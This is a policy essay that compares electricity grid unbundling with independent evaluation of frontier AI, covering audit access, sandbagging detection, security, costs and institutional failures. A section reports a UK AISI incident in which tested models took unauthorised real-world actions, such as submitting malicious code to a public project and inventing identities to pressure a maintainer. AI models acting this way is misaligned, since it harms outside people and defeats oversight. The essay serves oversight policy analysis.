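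Second-level access would help auditors search for sandbagging by letting them examine a model's internals. They could also build tests from real tasks, which would give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Records of actual use are better still because they involve no test, but they show rare harms only after someone has suffered them.

The developer's own testers face the same difficulty, so it is a weak argument for leaving the testing to them. Their one advantage is that they know what the model saw in training, including any exercises that resembled the tests. An outside evaluator would need those training records to judge whether a good result means much, and developers guard them closely.

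### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can be copied like any other file, and a thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Each outside evaluator with a password is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and an evaluator that works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another.

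The usual solution is for auditors to view sensitive information at the developer's offices. Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents there, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and take no copies. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers on similar terms. The grid's standards let neighbouring operators request the data behind a company's calculation, while separate rules covered what the company disclosed to customers. Jackson and colleagues also recommend tiered disclosure for AI risk models.

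Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over. This protects the material, but the auditor has to trust the summary. If the developer supplies the summarising system, the auditor might be little better off than with a written assurance. For the summaries to be more useful than that, the auditor would at least need to choose the system and be able to check some of its summaries against the originals.

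Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer saw their tests, it could train a model to pass them. UK AISI adds that detailed knowledge of dangerous methods, and of the people who might use them, is often highly sensitive. Evaluators could keep the tests on their own computers, but then the model's weights would have to leave the developer's building. Computers that neither side could secretly read or alter would protect both the tests and the weights, but they depend on the same kind of hardware checks as the fourth level, and those checks are not ready.

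Security is therefore a serious objection to giving many outside teams a copy of the weights, but a much weaker objection to showing one vetted team the test logs, release checklists and records of past incidents on site. Those records are also what an auditor needs most at the second level.

### Which functions depend on the developer's candour

Setting standards is the safety function that depends least on any one developer's secrets. A standards body needs to know what current models can do and which safeguards are practical, but it can learn this from several companies and from outside research. Its main difficulty is that the science is immature, which more openness from developers would not fix.

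Anyone can easily verify that a public service has halted by checking whether the model still answers. To confirm that the developer has also stopped using the model internally, an overseer would need records of the developer's computing use. An overseer cannot confirm from any record that every downloaded copy has stopped running.

An overseer can monitor a model on the developer's servers largely through verifiable data, provided the logs are complete and nobody can alter them unnoticed. Today the overseer would have to take the developer's word for both. Investigators can use the same logs after an incident if the developer has kept them. FERC proposed in 2006 that companies keep their posted transmission data for five years so auditors could examine it. The Reliant case shows the value of keeping records that nobody intended for the regulator, and of having the power to demand them. But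 investigators also need employees to explain what the records mean, and some of the most important conversations may never have been recorded.

Testing depends on the developer's candour mainly when the result is reassuring. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, another tester can repeat it. But a test that finds no danger means little unless the developer provided the right model, disclosed its best methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and said what the training data contained.

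Release approval has the same weakness. An auditor can verify that the developer ran the required tests and that the right people signed the form, but not that they were right to sign it. A regulator could respond as electricity regulators did with bid caps, by setting a limit that applies whether or not it can discover the truth. For example, it could keep a model off the market until the developer produced specified evidence. A developer would then lose money by withholding that evidence, but an honest developer would also lose money whenever the regulator required evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

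## What separation costs and whether it has paid for itself

A utility that owns both power plants and lines can plan them together and share staff between them, so splitting it up usually raises costs. Running an independent operator also costs money. Regulators accepted these costs because they expected competition and wider trade to save more. Economists have since measured most of the costs and savings, though rarely for the same companies or the same kind of separation.

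### Measuring what an integrated company saves

Vertical economies are the savings from having one company carry out successive stages of production. Gugler and colleagues measure them as a share of what separate companies would spend:

vertical economies = [C(G, 0) + C(0, T) − C(G, T)] ÷ [C(G, 0) + C(0, T)]

G is the electricity generated in a year and T is the length of the transmission lines. C(G, T) is the cost to one company of generating electricity and running the lines, C(G, 0) is a company's cost if it only generates, and C(0, T) is its cost if it only runs lines.

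Some studies report how much integration saves and others how much separation adds, so their percentages are not quite comparable. Suppose two separate companies would spend $800 million and $200 million a year, and an integrated company could do the same work for $860 million. Integration would save $140 million out of $1,000 million, or 14 percent. Splitting the integrated company would add the same $140 million to costs of $860 million, an increase of 16 percent.

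An integrated company can save money by repairing a line while the plant that depends on it is shut for maintenance. It can also choose the site of a new plant and the route of its line together, and use the same offices, software and administrative staff for its plants and lines.

Researchers can see what an integrated utility spends, but not what its generation and network businesses would spend as separate companies. They collect data from many companies and fit an equation that relates cost to generation, network output, wages, fuel prices and interest rates. One term represents fixed costs, such as a headquarters, that separate companies would have to pay twice. Another measures whether running more lines makes generation cheaper. They then set one of the two outputs to zero to estimate the cost of a company that produces only the other.

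This last step is the weakest. Gugler and colleagues had 242 yearly observations from 28 large European utilities, but only about 29 came from companies that ran lines and owned no plants, and Gugler and colleagues warn that this type of equation can fit badly when an output is zero. Triebs and Pollitt (2015), in *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures*, add that most such studies predict the costs of a break-up without data from an actual one.

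### Why the estimates differ

Most of the earlier research that Gugler and colleagues review is about separating generation from local distribution. Kaserman and Mayo (1991) made an influential early estimate, Kwoka (2002) found some of the largest savings from integration, and Triebs and colleagues (2016) found some of the smallest. Arocena, Saal and Coelli (2009), in *Measuring economies of horizontal and vertical integration*, estimated how much costs would rise if an average American utility split up. Only Gugler and colleagues, and Roland Meyer in a study of American utilities, estimated the loss from separating generation from transmission.

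| Study | Companies and period | Stages separated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaserman and Mayo | 74 US companies, 1981 | Generation and distribution | 12% saving from integration |
| Kwoka | 147 US utilities, 1989 | Generation and all networks | 27% saving at median size, 42% at average size |
| Arocena and colleagues | 116 US utilities, 2001 | Generation and distribution | 8.1% cost increase from separation |
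| Triebs and colleagues | US utilities, 2000–2003 | Generation and distribution | 4.4% saving |
| Meyer's US study | US utilities, 2001–2008 | Generation and transmission | About 4% saving |
| Gugler and colleagues | 28 European utilities, 2000–2010 | Generation and transmission | 14% saving at median size, 21% at average size |

Size explains part of the range, since bigger utilities seem to save more from integration. In Gugler and colleagues' data, the median integrated utility generated 45.5 terawatt-hours a year, but a few very large ones raised the average to 117.4. Size cannot explain the whole range, though, because a study of mostly small Swiss utilities found savings of more than 40 percent.

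The estimates also depend on the method used. Later researchers criticised Kaserman and Mayo for not subtracting the cost of the power that utilities bought from others. Arocena and colleagues think that some of the large estimates came from incomplete equations. Triebs and colleagues found a much smaller loss after allowing for the possibility that specialised companies work differently from integrated ones, instead of treating them as integrated companies with one part missing.

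The cost of separation may depend most on where regulators divide the company. Meyer (2012), in *Vertical Economies and the Costs of Separating Electricity Supply*, reviewed the research and put the loss from separating a network at 2 to 8 percent. He thought costs might rise permanently by 20 percent or more where reforms also separated generation from retail, as in some American states. A retailer without plants has to buy power at fluctuating prices, and a generator without retail customers cannot be sure of selling its power. An integrated company avoids both risks.

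The savings from integration also depend on the type of plant. Arocena and colleagues found large savings from combining distribution with nuclear and conventional plants, but little evidence of savings from combining it with hydroelectric plants. They concluded that applying one rule to every utility would probably be a mistake.

Estimates of the loss from separating transmission alone still range from about 4 percent to 21 percent. Meyer warned against applying his American figure to Europe, where the industry was structured differently. Many American utilities had already let regional operators run their lines, so some of the loss may have occurred before he measured it. Neither study measures what a utility loses when it keeps its lines and gives up only control of them. That loss is presumably smaller, since the utility can still share offices and repair crews.

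Arocena and colleagues also calculate that generation costs would have to fall by 11 percent to recover the loss. Suppose an integrated utility spends $100 million a year, and the two companies spend $108.1 million after separation. Distribution remains a monopoly, so competition can recover the $8.1 million only by making generation cheaper. The 11 percent figure implies that generation accounts for about $74 million of the total.

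That is a demanding target. Fabrizio and colleagues (2007), as summarised by Triebs and Pollitt, found that utilities' plants in restructured states cut labour by 3 percent and non-fuel expenses by up to 5 percent. Their fuel use fell by at most 1.4 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. These figures exclude plants that utilities had sold, which may have improved more.

### What an operator costs to run

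Pollitt and colleagues cite an estimate by Greenfield and Kwoka (2011) that a full system operator costs about $150 million a year for every 280,000 gigawatt-hours it handles, or about $0.54 per megawatt-hour. An operator that does only the required minimum would cost $68 million, or about $0.24 per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay a little over $5 a year for a full operator.

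If power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, the operator adds about 1 percent. Losing vertical economies of 4 percent would cost $2 per megawatt-hour, and losing 14 percent would cost $7. The lost coordination is therefore probably a much larger expense than the new operator, although it never appears on a bill.

Greenfield and Kwoka's rate assumes that an operator's costs rise in proportion to the electricity it handles. Since even a small region needs a control room and software, the rate probably understates the cost for small operators and overstates it for large ones. It also excludes any savings from work that utilities can stop doing once the operator takes it over.

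### What better dispatch saved

The best evidence that separation has benefits concerns which plants run. In October 2004, nineteen Midwestern companies, including seven subsidiaries of American Electric Power, joined PJM. The nineteen had previously traded power through private deals. *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Mansur and White, 2008) compares the months before and after they joined. The companies, their plants and the power lines stayed the same, while the rules of trade changed on a single day.

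Mansur and White use a small network to show what private deals can miss. Power lines connect three companies, A, B and C, in a triangle. Power costs $5 per unit at A, $15 at B and $16 at C. B needs 900 units for its customers and would like to buy them all from A. But electricity takes every available path, so a third of what A sends to B travels through C, and the line from A to C can carry only 100 units. B can therefore buy only 300 units from A, which saves $3,000 compared with using its own power.

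B could save more by also buying 300 units from C, even though C's power costs $1 more per unit than B's own. A third of C's power would reach B by way of A, flowing opposite to the existing power on the crowded line and making room for another 300 units from A. B would then save $10 on each of 600 units and lose $1 on each of 300, for a total saving of $5,700. A company that negotiates one deal at a time has little reason to consider C's offer. On a real network with thousands of locations, it would also need to know what every other company was producing. An operator that receives all the offers at once can calculate the cheapest combination.

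After the companies joined PJM, the gap between Midwestern and PJM prices shrank by 35 to 49 percent for daytime power and by 37 to 81 percent for nighttime power. Cheap Midwestern plants produced more power and sent it east. Mansur and White estimate the gain at $162 million to $181 million a year. PJM and the new members had one-time costs of about $40 million to make the change. That figure leaves out any increase in PJM's annual expenses, but the gain would still be large after counting it. The companies had agreed to join years earlier as part of a merger settlement, so it is less likely that they chose a favorable time to join.

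*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala 2022) found a similar effect across the country. Areas adopted market dispatch at different times between 1999 and 2012, so Cicala could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Production costs fell by 5 percent. Areas traded 25 percent more electricity with one another and gained 55 percent more from trade, and the cost of running uneconomical plants fell by 16 percent. NBER's *Imperfect Electricity Markets versus Imperfect Regulation*, a summary of an earlier version, puts the saving at $3 billion a year.

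The seven American operators that Pollitt lists handled just under 2 million gigawatt-hours a year around 2010. At Greenfield and Kwoka's rate, running them would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or a little over a third of Cicala's estimated saving.

The result is less favourable for MISO, the Midwestern operator. The consultancy Brattle (2009) estimated that MISO saved about $261 million a year in fuel and sulphur dioxide emission costs. Pollitt's figures show MISO handling about 554,000 gigawatt-hours, which would cost almost $300 million at the same rate. The comparison is rough, because the rate may be too high for such a large operator and MISO also took over some work from utilities. Still, an operator can improve dispatch and barely cover its own costs.

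These savings don't account for the full harm from pollution. Market dispatch favoured the cheapest plants, many of which burned coal. Asgari, Malloy and Liu, in *Market Dispatch and Emissions in U.S. Electricity Markets*, estimate that the switch increased environmental damage by a net $2 billion to $11 billion a year. The midpoint of that range exceeds Cicala's $3 billion in savings. The estimate comes from a draft still under revision, but it shows how a reform can save the industry money and leave society worse off.

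### Whether customers gained

Pollitt, Sadeghi and Triebs tried to measure the overall effect of breaking up American utilities. They followed 138 utilities from 1994 to 2006, 29 of which sold most of their power plants, and compared each utility's costs with those of the best performers. They estimated the combined effect of competition and separation by comparing the 29 with utilities in states that had not restructured, and the effect of separation alone by comparing the 29 with utilities that had kept their plants in restructured states.

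The combined effect was positive in all three versions of the model. It was at most about $16 billion, or 8.5 percent of the costs of the 29 utilities after they sold their plants, and less than a third of that in the least favourable version. Separation alone saved money in two versions and lost money in the third. Its effect also looked worse in the first few years than later, perhaps because companies needed time to adjust.

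Their results depend heavily on how they model the industry. In an earlier version of the paper, Triebs and Pollitt studied the same number of utilities over the same years, but their main model showed a combined effect of almost exactly zero, while other models went as high as $24 billion. They also gave separation most of the credit, whereas in the 2024 version Pollitt and colleagues conclude that the benefits of competition outweigh the probable costs of separation. The combined effect now looks fairly certain to be positive, but how to divide the credit between competition and separation is still uncertain. Pollitt and colleagues also did not study the separation of transmission or count what the independent operators spent, so their results do not show whether taking the grid away from utilities paid for itself.

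In *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, MacKay and Mercadal (2022) matched utilities in deregulated states with similar ones in states that kept traditional regulation. Generation became cheaper in the deregulated states, but customers there paid more. Between 2000 and 2016, the gap between retail prices and the cost of generation grew by $15 per megawatt-hour, or 19 percent of the 1999 price. About $9 of this arose in wholesale trade, which MacKay and Mercadal attribute to the market power of generators.

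Separation itself may have contributed to that market power. Suppose a company with 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity has promised 900 to its own customers at a fixed price. It gains little if the market price rises, because it has only 100 megawatts left to sell at that price. If it sells its plants to a company without customers, the new owner gains on all 1,000. MacKay and Mercadal cite research showing that electricity markets are more competitive when generators also serve customers.

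Other economists dispute the size of the price effect. According to Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?*, Jim Bushnell has pointed out that, outside California, prices rose by similar amounts in restructured states and states with integrated utilities. He and Severin Borenstein had earlier attributed much of the difference in prices to the cost of natural gas, which affects market prices more than regulated ones. MacKay and Mercadal reply that gas became cheaper in the second half of their study period while the gap between price and cost kept growing.

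Their data also show that some of the early separation was mainly nominal. Utilities transferred plants to sister companies or signed long-term contracts with them, so unaffiliated companies' market share rose years later than ownership records suggested. Prices rose much more once the separation was real, so an evaluation in the first few years would have missed most of the effect.

A milder reform in Germany had a more encouraging result. Utilities with more than 100,000 customers had to put their local networks into legally separate companies, but could keep owning them. *Unbundling, Regulation and Pricing* (Heim, Krieger and Liebensteiner, 2018) compared these networks with those of smaller utilities, most of which stayed integrated. The separated networks charged about 5 percent less than the integrated ones under the old price rules, and the difference grew to 9 percent after the regulator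 began to reward efficiency. This suggests that separation works better when the regulator also gives the network a reason to cut costs.

### Investment in the lines

The European Commission had expected separately owned grid companies to invest more, since they have no power plants to protect from competitors. But in economic theory, they may also have a reason to invest less. A company that owns only lines may profit from keeping capacity scarce if it can charge more for it, while an integrated company also earns money from the extra sales that a new line allows.

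Heim and colleagues report that a 2013 study of European countries by Gugler and others supported the second view, finding that ownership unbundling reduced investment in the grid. We cannot tell from total investment whether the lines that went unbuilt were worth building. An integrated utility may invest heavily in lines that help its own plants and very little in lines that would help a rival, so the grid could be better even with less investment.

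In the United States, independent operators can plan new transmission lines without favouring anyone, but they cannot prevent opposition from companies that would lose profits. *Transmission lowers US generation costs but generator incentives are not aligned* (2026) explains that new lines would lower the overall cost of electricity but also cut the profits of generators in areas where electricity is expensive. American procedures for siting and paying for lines give those generators many chances to delay or block them.

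### How much independence contributed

An independent operator was usually introduced along with a central market and a larger trading area. AI developers might copy the independence but not the other two, so it matters which of the three saved the money. In a few American cases, some of these changed while others stayed the same.

| Change | Operator's independence | Market and trading area | Estimated result |
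|---|---|---|---|
| Texas opened a central auction | No change | New market, same area | About $59 million a year saved |
| MISO began regional service | New | Larger area, no central market yet | Costs fell 1.35% |
| MISO opened its central market | No change | New market | Costs fell another 2.61% |
| Midwestern companies joined PJM | New for those companies | New market and larger area | $162–181 million a year gained |

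*The Efficiency and Environmental Impacts of Market Organization* (Brehm and Zhang, 2019) studied the change in Texas, where an already independent operator replaced private trading with a central auction. The saving therefore came from better information about offers, not from independence. In Brattle's study of MISO, about two-thirds of the percentage saving came when the central market opened. The other third came when MISO took over regional service, and much of that may be due to the larger area.

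Independence could still have made the other changes possible. A central market needs every generator to reveal what it can produce and at what price. Companies that had withheld operating data from a competitor's control room had less to fear from sharing it with an operator that owned no plants. On this view, independence saved little by itself, but the market would have worked badly or not at all without it.

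This argument is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. A test would need to compare two similar regions with the same market rules, one run by an independent operator and the other by a utility. The argument also gives only weak support for independent AI evaluation. Grid operators used their neutral position to coordinate trade among many companies. An AI evaluator would mostly examine companies one at a time, so it would have no similar gains from trade to offset its costs.

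### What outside evaluation of AI would cost

We can't use the grid percentages to estimate what separating AI safety functions would cost. The cost formula needs a measured quantity of each output, such as megawatt-hours or miles of line, and nobody has a comparable unit for safety. Without one, an evaluator could appear efficient by testing less. Testing is also presumably a much smaller share of a developer's spending than generation is of a utility's. But the same kinds of costs would arise, and we can say something about their size.

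Audit fees are probably the smallest cost of separation. Brundage and colleagues forecast that a basic audit would cost no more than $600,000 and the most demanding ones several million dollars a year. A developer just large enough to fall under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and a $5 million audit would add 0.15 percent to that. The same fee would be a much heavier burden for a small company, which is a reason to exempt small companies or pay for their audits with public money.

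Delaying a release could cost far more than auditing the model. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $1 billion a year, and an evaluator holds it back for 30 days, the period Demis Hassabis proposed. The developer would lose about $82 million in revenue, more than a hundred times the price of a basic audit. Some of this is not a loss to society, because customers may buy from a competitor in the meantime or spend the money later. If every developer waits equally long, none loses its place to a rival, but customers still get useful models a month late.

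The wait also depends on how thoroughly outsiders test. A developer can do some of its other release preparations during the test, such as training support staff, so the delay may be shorter than the test itself. An evaluator could shorten the delay further by starting on an unfinished model, but the model it tests might then differ from the one the developer eventually sells.

In AI, the nearest equivalent to a split utility's second headquarters is duplicated expertise. A developer would still need its own testers to check its work during training, and the outside body would need more of the same scarce people. This kind of duplication is mostly waste on the grid, but it may be part of the benefit in testing. If two teams each miss one dangerous flaw in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in 25 will get past both. Teams that use the same methods will make many of the same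 mistakes, so a second team is most useful when it works differently from the first.

Secure access requires rooms, computers and vetted staff, and much of this expense would recur for each pairing of an evaluator with a developer. Ten evaluators that each examined five developers would need 50 arrangements, while one shared team would need five. Competition among evaluators, which Ball wants, would therefore increase the cost of security and the number of people who might leak a secret.

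Separating power plants from transmission lines can make them harder to coordinate, and the closest equivalent problem in AI is slower fixes. If a developer updated its model almost weekly and each update needed two weeks of outside review, the evaluator would always be reviewing about two versions and users would always have an old one. That would be dangerous when an update repaired a safeguard that attackers had learned to defeat. A regulator could avoid the worst of this by letting developers install such repairs immediately and report them afterwards, as FERC did with grid operators in emergencies.

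Meyer's review suggests that the cost of separation depends heavily on which functions are separated. The same is probably true for AI, although his percentages do not apply there. An outside body that wrote standards would interrupt very little of a developer's work. One that decided on releases would interrupt it once for each major model. One that controlled testing during training would interrupt it continually, and would break up the exchange between testers and builders that makes internal safety work useful.

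A break-even calculation like the one by Arocena and colleagues is also possible here, although nobody can yet measure how much an evaluation reduces the probability of an accident. If all of the lost revenue of the developer above counts as a real cost, an evaluation with a $600,000 audit costs about $83 million. If the evaluation could only prevent an accident that did $1 billion of damage, it would break even by making that accident 8.3 percentage points less likely. For an accident that did $100 billion of damage, 0.083 points would be enough. The cost is easier to reduce than the probability is to measure. Shortening the wait from 30 days to ten would lower the total to about $28 million, while a free audit would save only $600,000.

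## What happens when the independent body fails

An $83 million evaluation pays for itself only if the evaluator usually catches the danger. Independent bodies make mistakes, and giving them a task creates a new boundary that information has to cross. Reliability (keeping the power on) is the part of a grid operator's work that most resembles AI safety, because nobody notices success and a failure can spread before anyone understands it. Two of the worst American power failures, in 2003 and 2021, happened in areas that already had an independent operator.

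### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 the power failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the United States run from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the failure to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran its own part of the grid. MISO, the Midwestern operator, was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, whose job was to monitor a wider region and help in emergencies. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid to the south, and PJM was its reliability coordinator.

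Grid operators must keep the system in a state where losing any one line or plant will not overload the rest. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to prepare for the next one, which they can do only if they know which line or plant failed.

| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | FirstEnergy's alarm software failed | Its operators did not notice |
| 2:27 pm | A line shared with AEP failed briefly | AEP called FirstEnergy, whose screens showed nothing wrong |
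| 3:05 pm | A first major line failed | MISO received the signal but did not recognise it |
| 3:32 pm | A second line failed | MISO saw an overload and called FirstEnergy, at first unaware of the cause |
| 3:41 pm | The line shared with AEP failed for good | AEP told FirstEnergy at 3:45 |
| 4:06 pm | A fourth line failed | Nobody could now stop the blackout from spreading |

FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate readings to MISO and AEP after the alarms stopped, but its operators assumed that the absence of alarms meant nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff knew that two servers had failed, but they restarted one and did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

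MISO had much of the data but could not use it. Its main analysis program lacked live information about one line in PJM's area, so it gave no usable results until 3:41. MISO's screens showed the first line failure as a switch changing position, and its staff did not discover the lost line until they read the log that evening. AEP and PJM noticed a growing overload and began arranging to cut 350 megawatts of scheduled trades, but investigators later calculated that this would hardly have helped. At 3:56 PJM warned FirstEnergy that its most important remaining line was overloaded, but FirstEnergy was using a higher limit for that line than everyone else and thought the trouble was on AEP's system.

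FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 p.m. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. MISO's authority to order such a cut was unclear because FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The Task Force thought MISO should have given the order anyway.

Pollitt describes this blackout, and others in Italy and Scandinavia that year, as failures of coordination between control areas, not within them. The Ohio evidence only partly supports him. NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, found seven violations of its standards: four by FirstEnergy, two by MISO and one that MISO shared with PJM. Better coordination might have exposed FirstEnergy's mistakes in time, but it made most of them inside its own control room.

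Some commenters on the investigation blamed the restructuring of the industry, because trade was now sending power over distances the lines were not designed for. The Task Force replied that companies would have prevented the blackout, or kept it within FirstEnergy's area, if they had followed the existing rules. It still recommended an independent study of whether competition was harming reliability.

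The blackout is weak evidence against independent operators, since MISO did not run FirstEnergy's grid. It is better evidence against giving an outside body responsibility without clear authority. MISO coordinated 37 separate control areas, whereas in New York one independent operator ran the whole grid. New York still lost power because the failure reached it from outside. An independent verification organization that could see a developer's records but only refer a danger to someone else would be in a similar position to MISO. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow it up to 72 hours to make that referral, whereas in Ohio the blackout became unstoppable an hour after the first major line failed.

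### From voluntary to mandatory standards

The industry had set up NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout in the north-east. For 35 years its standards were voluntary, and it relied on peer pressure and on the companies' shared interest in a stable grid. The companies had this interest because one company's failure could black out its neighbours, but it was not enough. A company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. NERC's regional councils, which the companies funded, provided its budget of $13 million a year. The Task Force wanted to replace this funding with a charge on the use of transmission lines.

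The standards were also vague, and FirstEnergy could read some of them as permitting inadequate practices. NERC had no standard for clearing trees, although overgrown trees caused the first three major line failures. FirstEnergy cleared its trees every five years, as much of the industry did, so an auditor who compared it with other utilities would have found nothing unusual.

Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards mandatory. NERC, the industry's body, writes and enforces the standards, while FERC, the government's regulator, approves them and can ask for new ones. The first mandatory standards took effect in 2007. This arrangement uses the engineers' knowledge and gives FERC the final decision, though FERC still depends on NERC to draft the standards.

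In the two decades after the 2003 blackout, North America had no cascading blackout as large. That is encouraging, but such blackouts are so rare that two decades without one prove little. Mandatory standards cover only the dangers that someone has written into them.

### What ERCOT controlled in February 2021

Texas had separated its electricity industry more than Ohio had. A 1999 law broke up its integrated utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a non-profit corporation that owns no power plants, ran most of the state's grid and its wholesale market.

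In February 2021 a severe winter storm left Texas with too little generation to meet demand. On 15 February the grid operator, ERCOT, declared its highest level of emergency and ordered transmission companies to cut off customers. More than 4 million people lost power, as Plautz reported in *Texas grid operator can't be sued over deadly winter storms* (2023). Hundreds died, and the Federalist Society's *Texas Supreme Court Rules ERCOT Is a Government Entity* (2023) cites one estimate of 700 deaths. It also cites ERCOT's statement that the grid was "seconds or minutes away" from complete failure when the cuts began.

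ERCOT thus did what FirstEnergy had failed to do, and it probably saved the grid. But it could only ration the available power. Other companies owned the plants and decided how well to protect them against the cold. Texas lawmakers did not require plant owners to prepare for extreme weather, or give ERCOT the authority to inspect the plants, until after the storm. Twenty years earlier, California's operator had also been unable to tell what was happening inside power plants, though the problem there was owners withholding power. An AI evaluator could also do its job well and still fail to prevent harm if the danger lay outside its authority, for example in how a customer connected an approved model to other systems.

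Responsibility for prices was divided too. The state regulator, the Public Utility Commission, told ERCOT to set the wholesale price at the maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. ERCOT stopped ordering power cuts on 17 February but kept the price there for another 32 hours. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, sued ERCOT and claimed that the delay led to $16 billion in overcharges.

In *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas* (2023), all nine justices of the Supreme Court of Texas agreed that CPS had to take its complaint to the commission first. The court also held, five to four, that ERCOT had sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a state without its consent. The majority reasoned that ERCOT, though legally a private corporation, was in effect an arm of the state because the commission had complete authority over its finances and operations. The majority said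 that ERCOT was still accountable to the legislature, which had replaced its board after the storm.

The dissenters wanted evidence that the commission had actually controlled the conduct in question. They also thought the decision "undermines public trust", as Curriden (2023) reported in *Texas Supreme Court*. The two lawsuits before the court concerned money, one over prices and the other over ERCOT's demand forecasts. But The Texas Tribune expected the ruling to also stop claims by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage (*ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm*, 2023). The ruling did not decide their claims against the companies that owned the plants.

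### Why an operator without assets is hard to penalise

The Texas majority also had a practical reason for immunity. ERCOT covers its costs with a fee on wholesale buyers and sellers of electricity and may not build up a surplus. If it lost a lawsuit, it would have to raise the fee, and the consumers it had harmed would pay the damages through higher bills. The $16 billion that CPS claimed would come to about $615 for each of the 26 million customers on the Texas grid.

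Most American independent operators have this problem because they are non-profits with no shareholders and own little besides control rooms and software. MISO's budget was about $273 million a year around 2010. The 2003 blackout did at least $4 billion of damage, so an operator of MISO's size would have needed almost 15 years of its budget to cover it. Customers would still pay for a smaller fine through the operator's charges.

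When National Grid both owned the lines in England and Wales and ran the system, it had a reason to favour new lines, but it was also easier to reward and punish. By Pollitt's figures, its incentive payments for running the system ranged from a gain of £48 million to a loss of £15 million, on system-operator revenue of about £83 million. National Grid could bear a loss of that size, 18 percent of the revenue, because it also earned money from its lines and had shareholders to absorb the loss. Britain presumably gave up most of this leverage when it bought the operator in 2024, since taxpayers or electricity customers would end up paying any fine.

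Regulators can instead punish the people in charge or replace the organisation. Texas can withdraw ERCOT's certification and transfer its assets to a successor, but the successor would probably have to hire the same engineers to run the same control room. The threat of replacement would be more credible for AI evaluators if several licensed organisations could test the same model, because a regulator could then close a careless one without stopping all testing. That is a good reason to license more than one, despite the extra cost of security.

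### A British test that reached outsiders

An AI evaluator can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026. Across ten of those runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

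UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete as intended. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. The actions began on 25 July, and UK AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security system detected unusual data leaving the building's research computers. The institute stopped the test within about an hour.

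UK AISI accepted that its design had contributed to the incident. It informed the affected parties, published its findings and planned an outside review by METR, another organisation that tests AI models. It is also adding live monitoring and will require staff to justify internet access for each test. UK AISI responded better than FirstEnergy did on the day of the blackout, but only after strangers had been exposed to the risk.

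The test conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the models had correct instructions. Better precautions by the tester would therefore have contained the behaviour but not removed it, and the developer shares responsibility for it. The size of that share is uncertain because UK AISI could not yet say when the models understood that they were acting in the real world.

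Keeping the tests inside the developer would probably not avoid the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents too, so the risk seems to come from testing capable models at all. But independent testing adds more places where an incident can happen. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues describe would work with some safeguards switched off even at the lowest level of access. A regulator that licensed ten evaluators would therefore need to inspect the precautions at all ten, preferably before the first test. The Task Force recommended something similar after 2003, when it urged FERC not to let a new grid operator start work until all its critical systems functioned.

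### A NERC for AI

Christopher Covino, a policy adviser writing for the think tank CEPA in 2024, proposed that Congress copy the 2005 arrangement. An industry body would write and enforce standards for AI developers, and a technically competent government agency would oversee it. The industry body could start from the developers' existing association, the Frontier Model Forum. Covino thought that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block a traditional regulator, while developers might accept self-regulation as the lesser evil. The bills before Congress in late 2026 would give government more power than he thought possible, but none has passed, so he may still be right about the politics.

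The proposal's advantage is that people who understand the models would set the standards. Covino acknowledges that developers could write weak rules or capture the body, and he wants strong oversight and a role for civil society. He also notes that the grid's self-regulation took decades to develop.

The main difficulty is that AI has not had those decades to develop standards. By 2005 NERC had a large body of standards that Congress could make mandatory, and some covered things an engineer could calculate, such as whether the grid would survive the loss of its largest plant. AI has no equivalent calculation. If Congress made the developers' present frameworks mandatory, it would be enforcing documents full of phrases like "may consider". FirstEnergy's case suggests that a company under pressure would read such phrases in its own favor.

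AI developers also have less reason to police one another. A utility that neglects the trees near its lines can black out its neighbours within minutes, and even that risk did not make the voluntary system work. An unsafe model might bring stricter regulation on the whole industry, but it would not directly stop a competitor's model from running. NERC dealt with about 140 control areas, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so each would have much more influence over a joint body.

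The government's role is probably the more useful part of the 2005 law. Simply making NERC's 2003 standards mandatory would not have required anyone to cut the trees sooner. An agency that can demand a standard by a certain date, and reject a weak one, could work with industry experts, public institutes or both.

### Who should pay when an approved model causes harm

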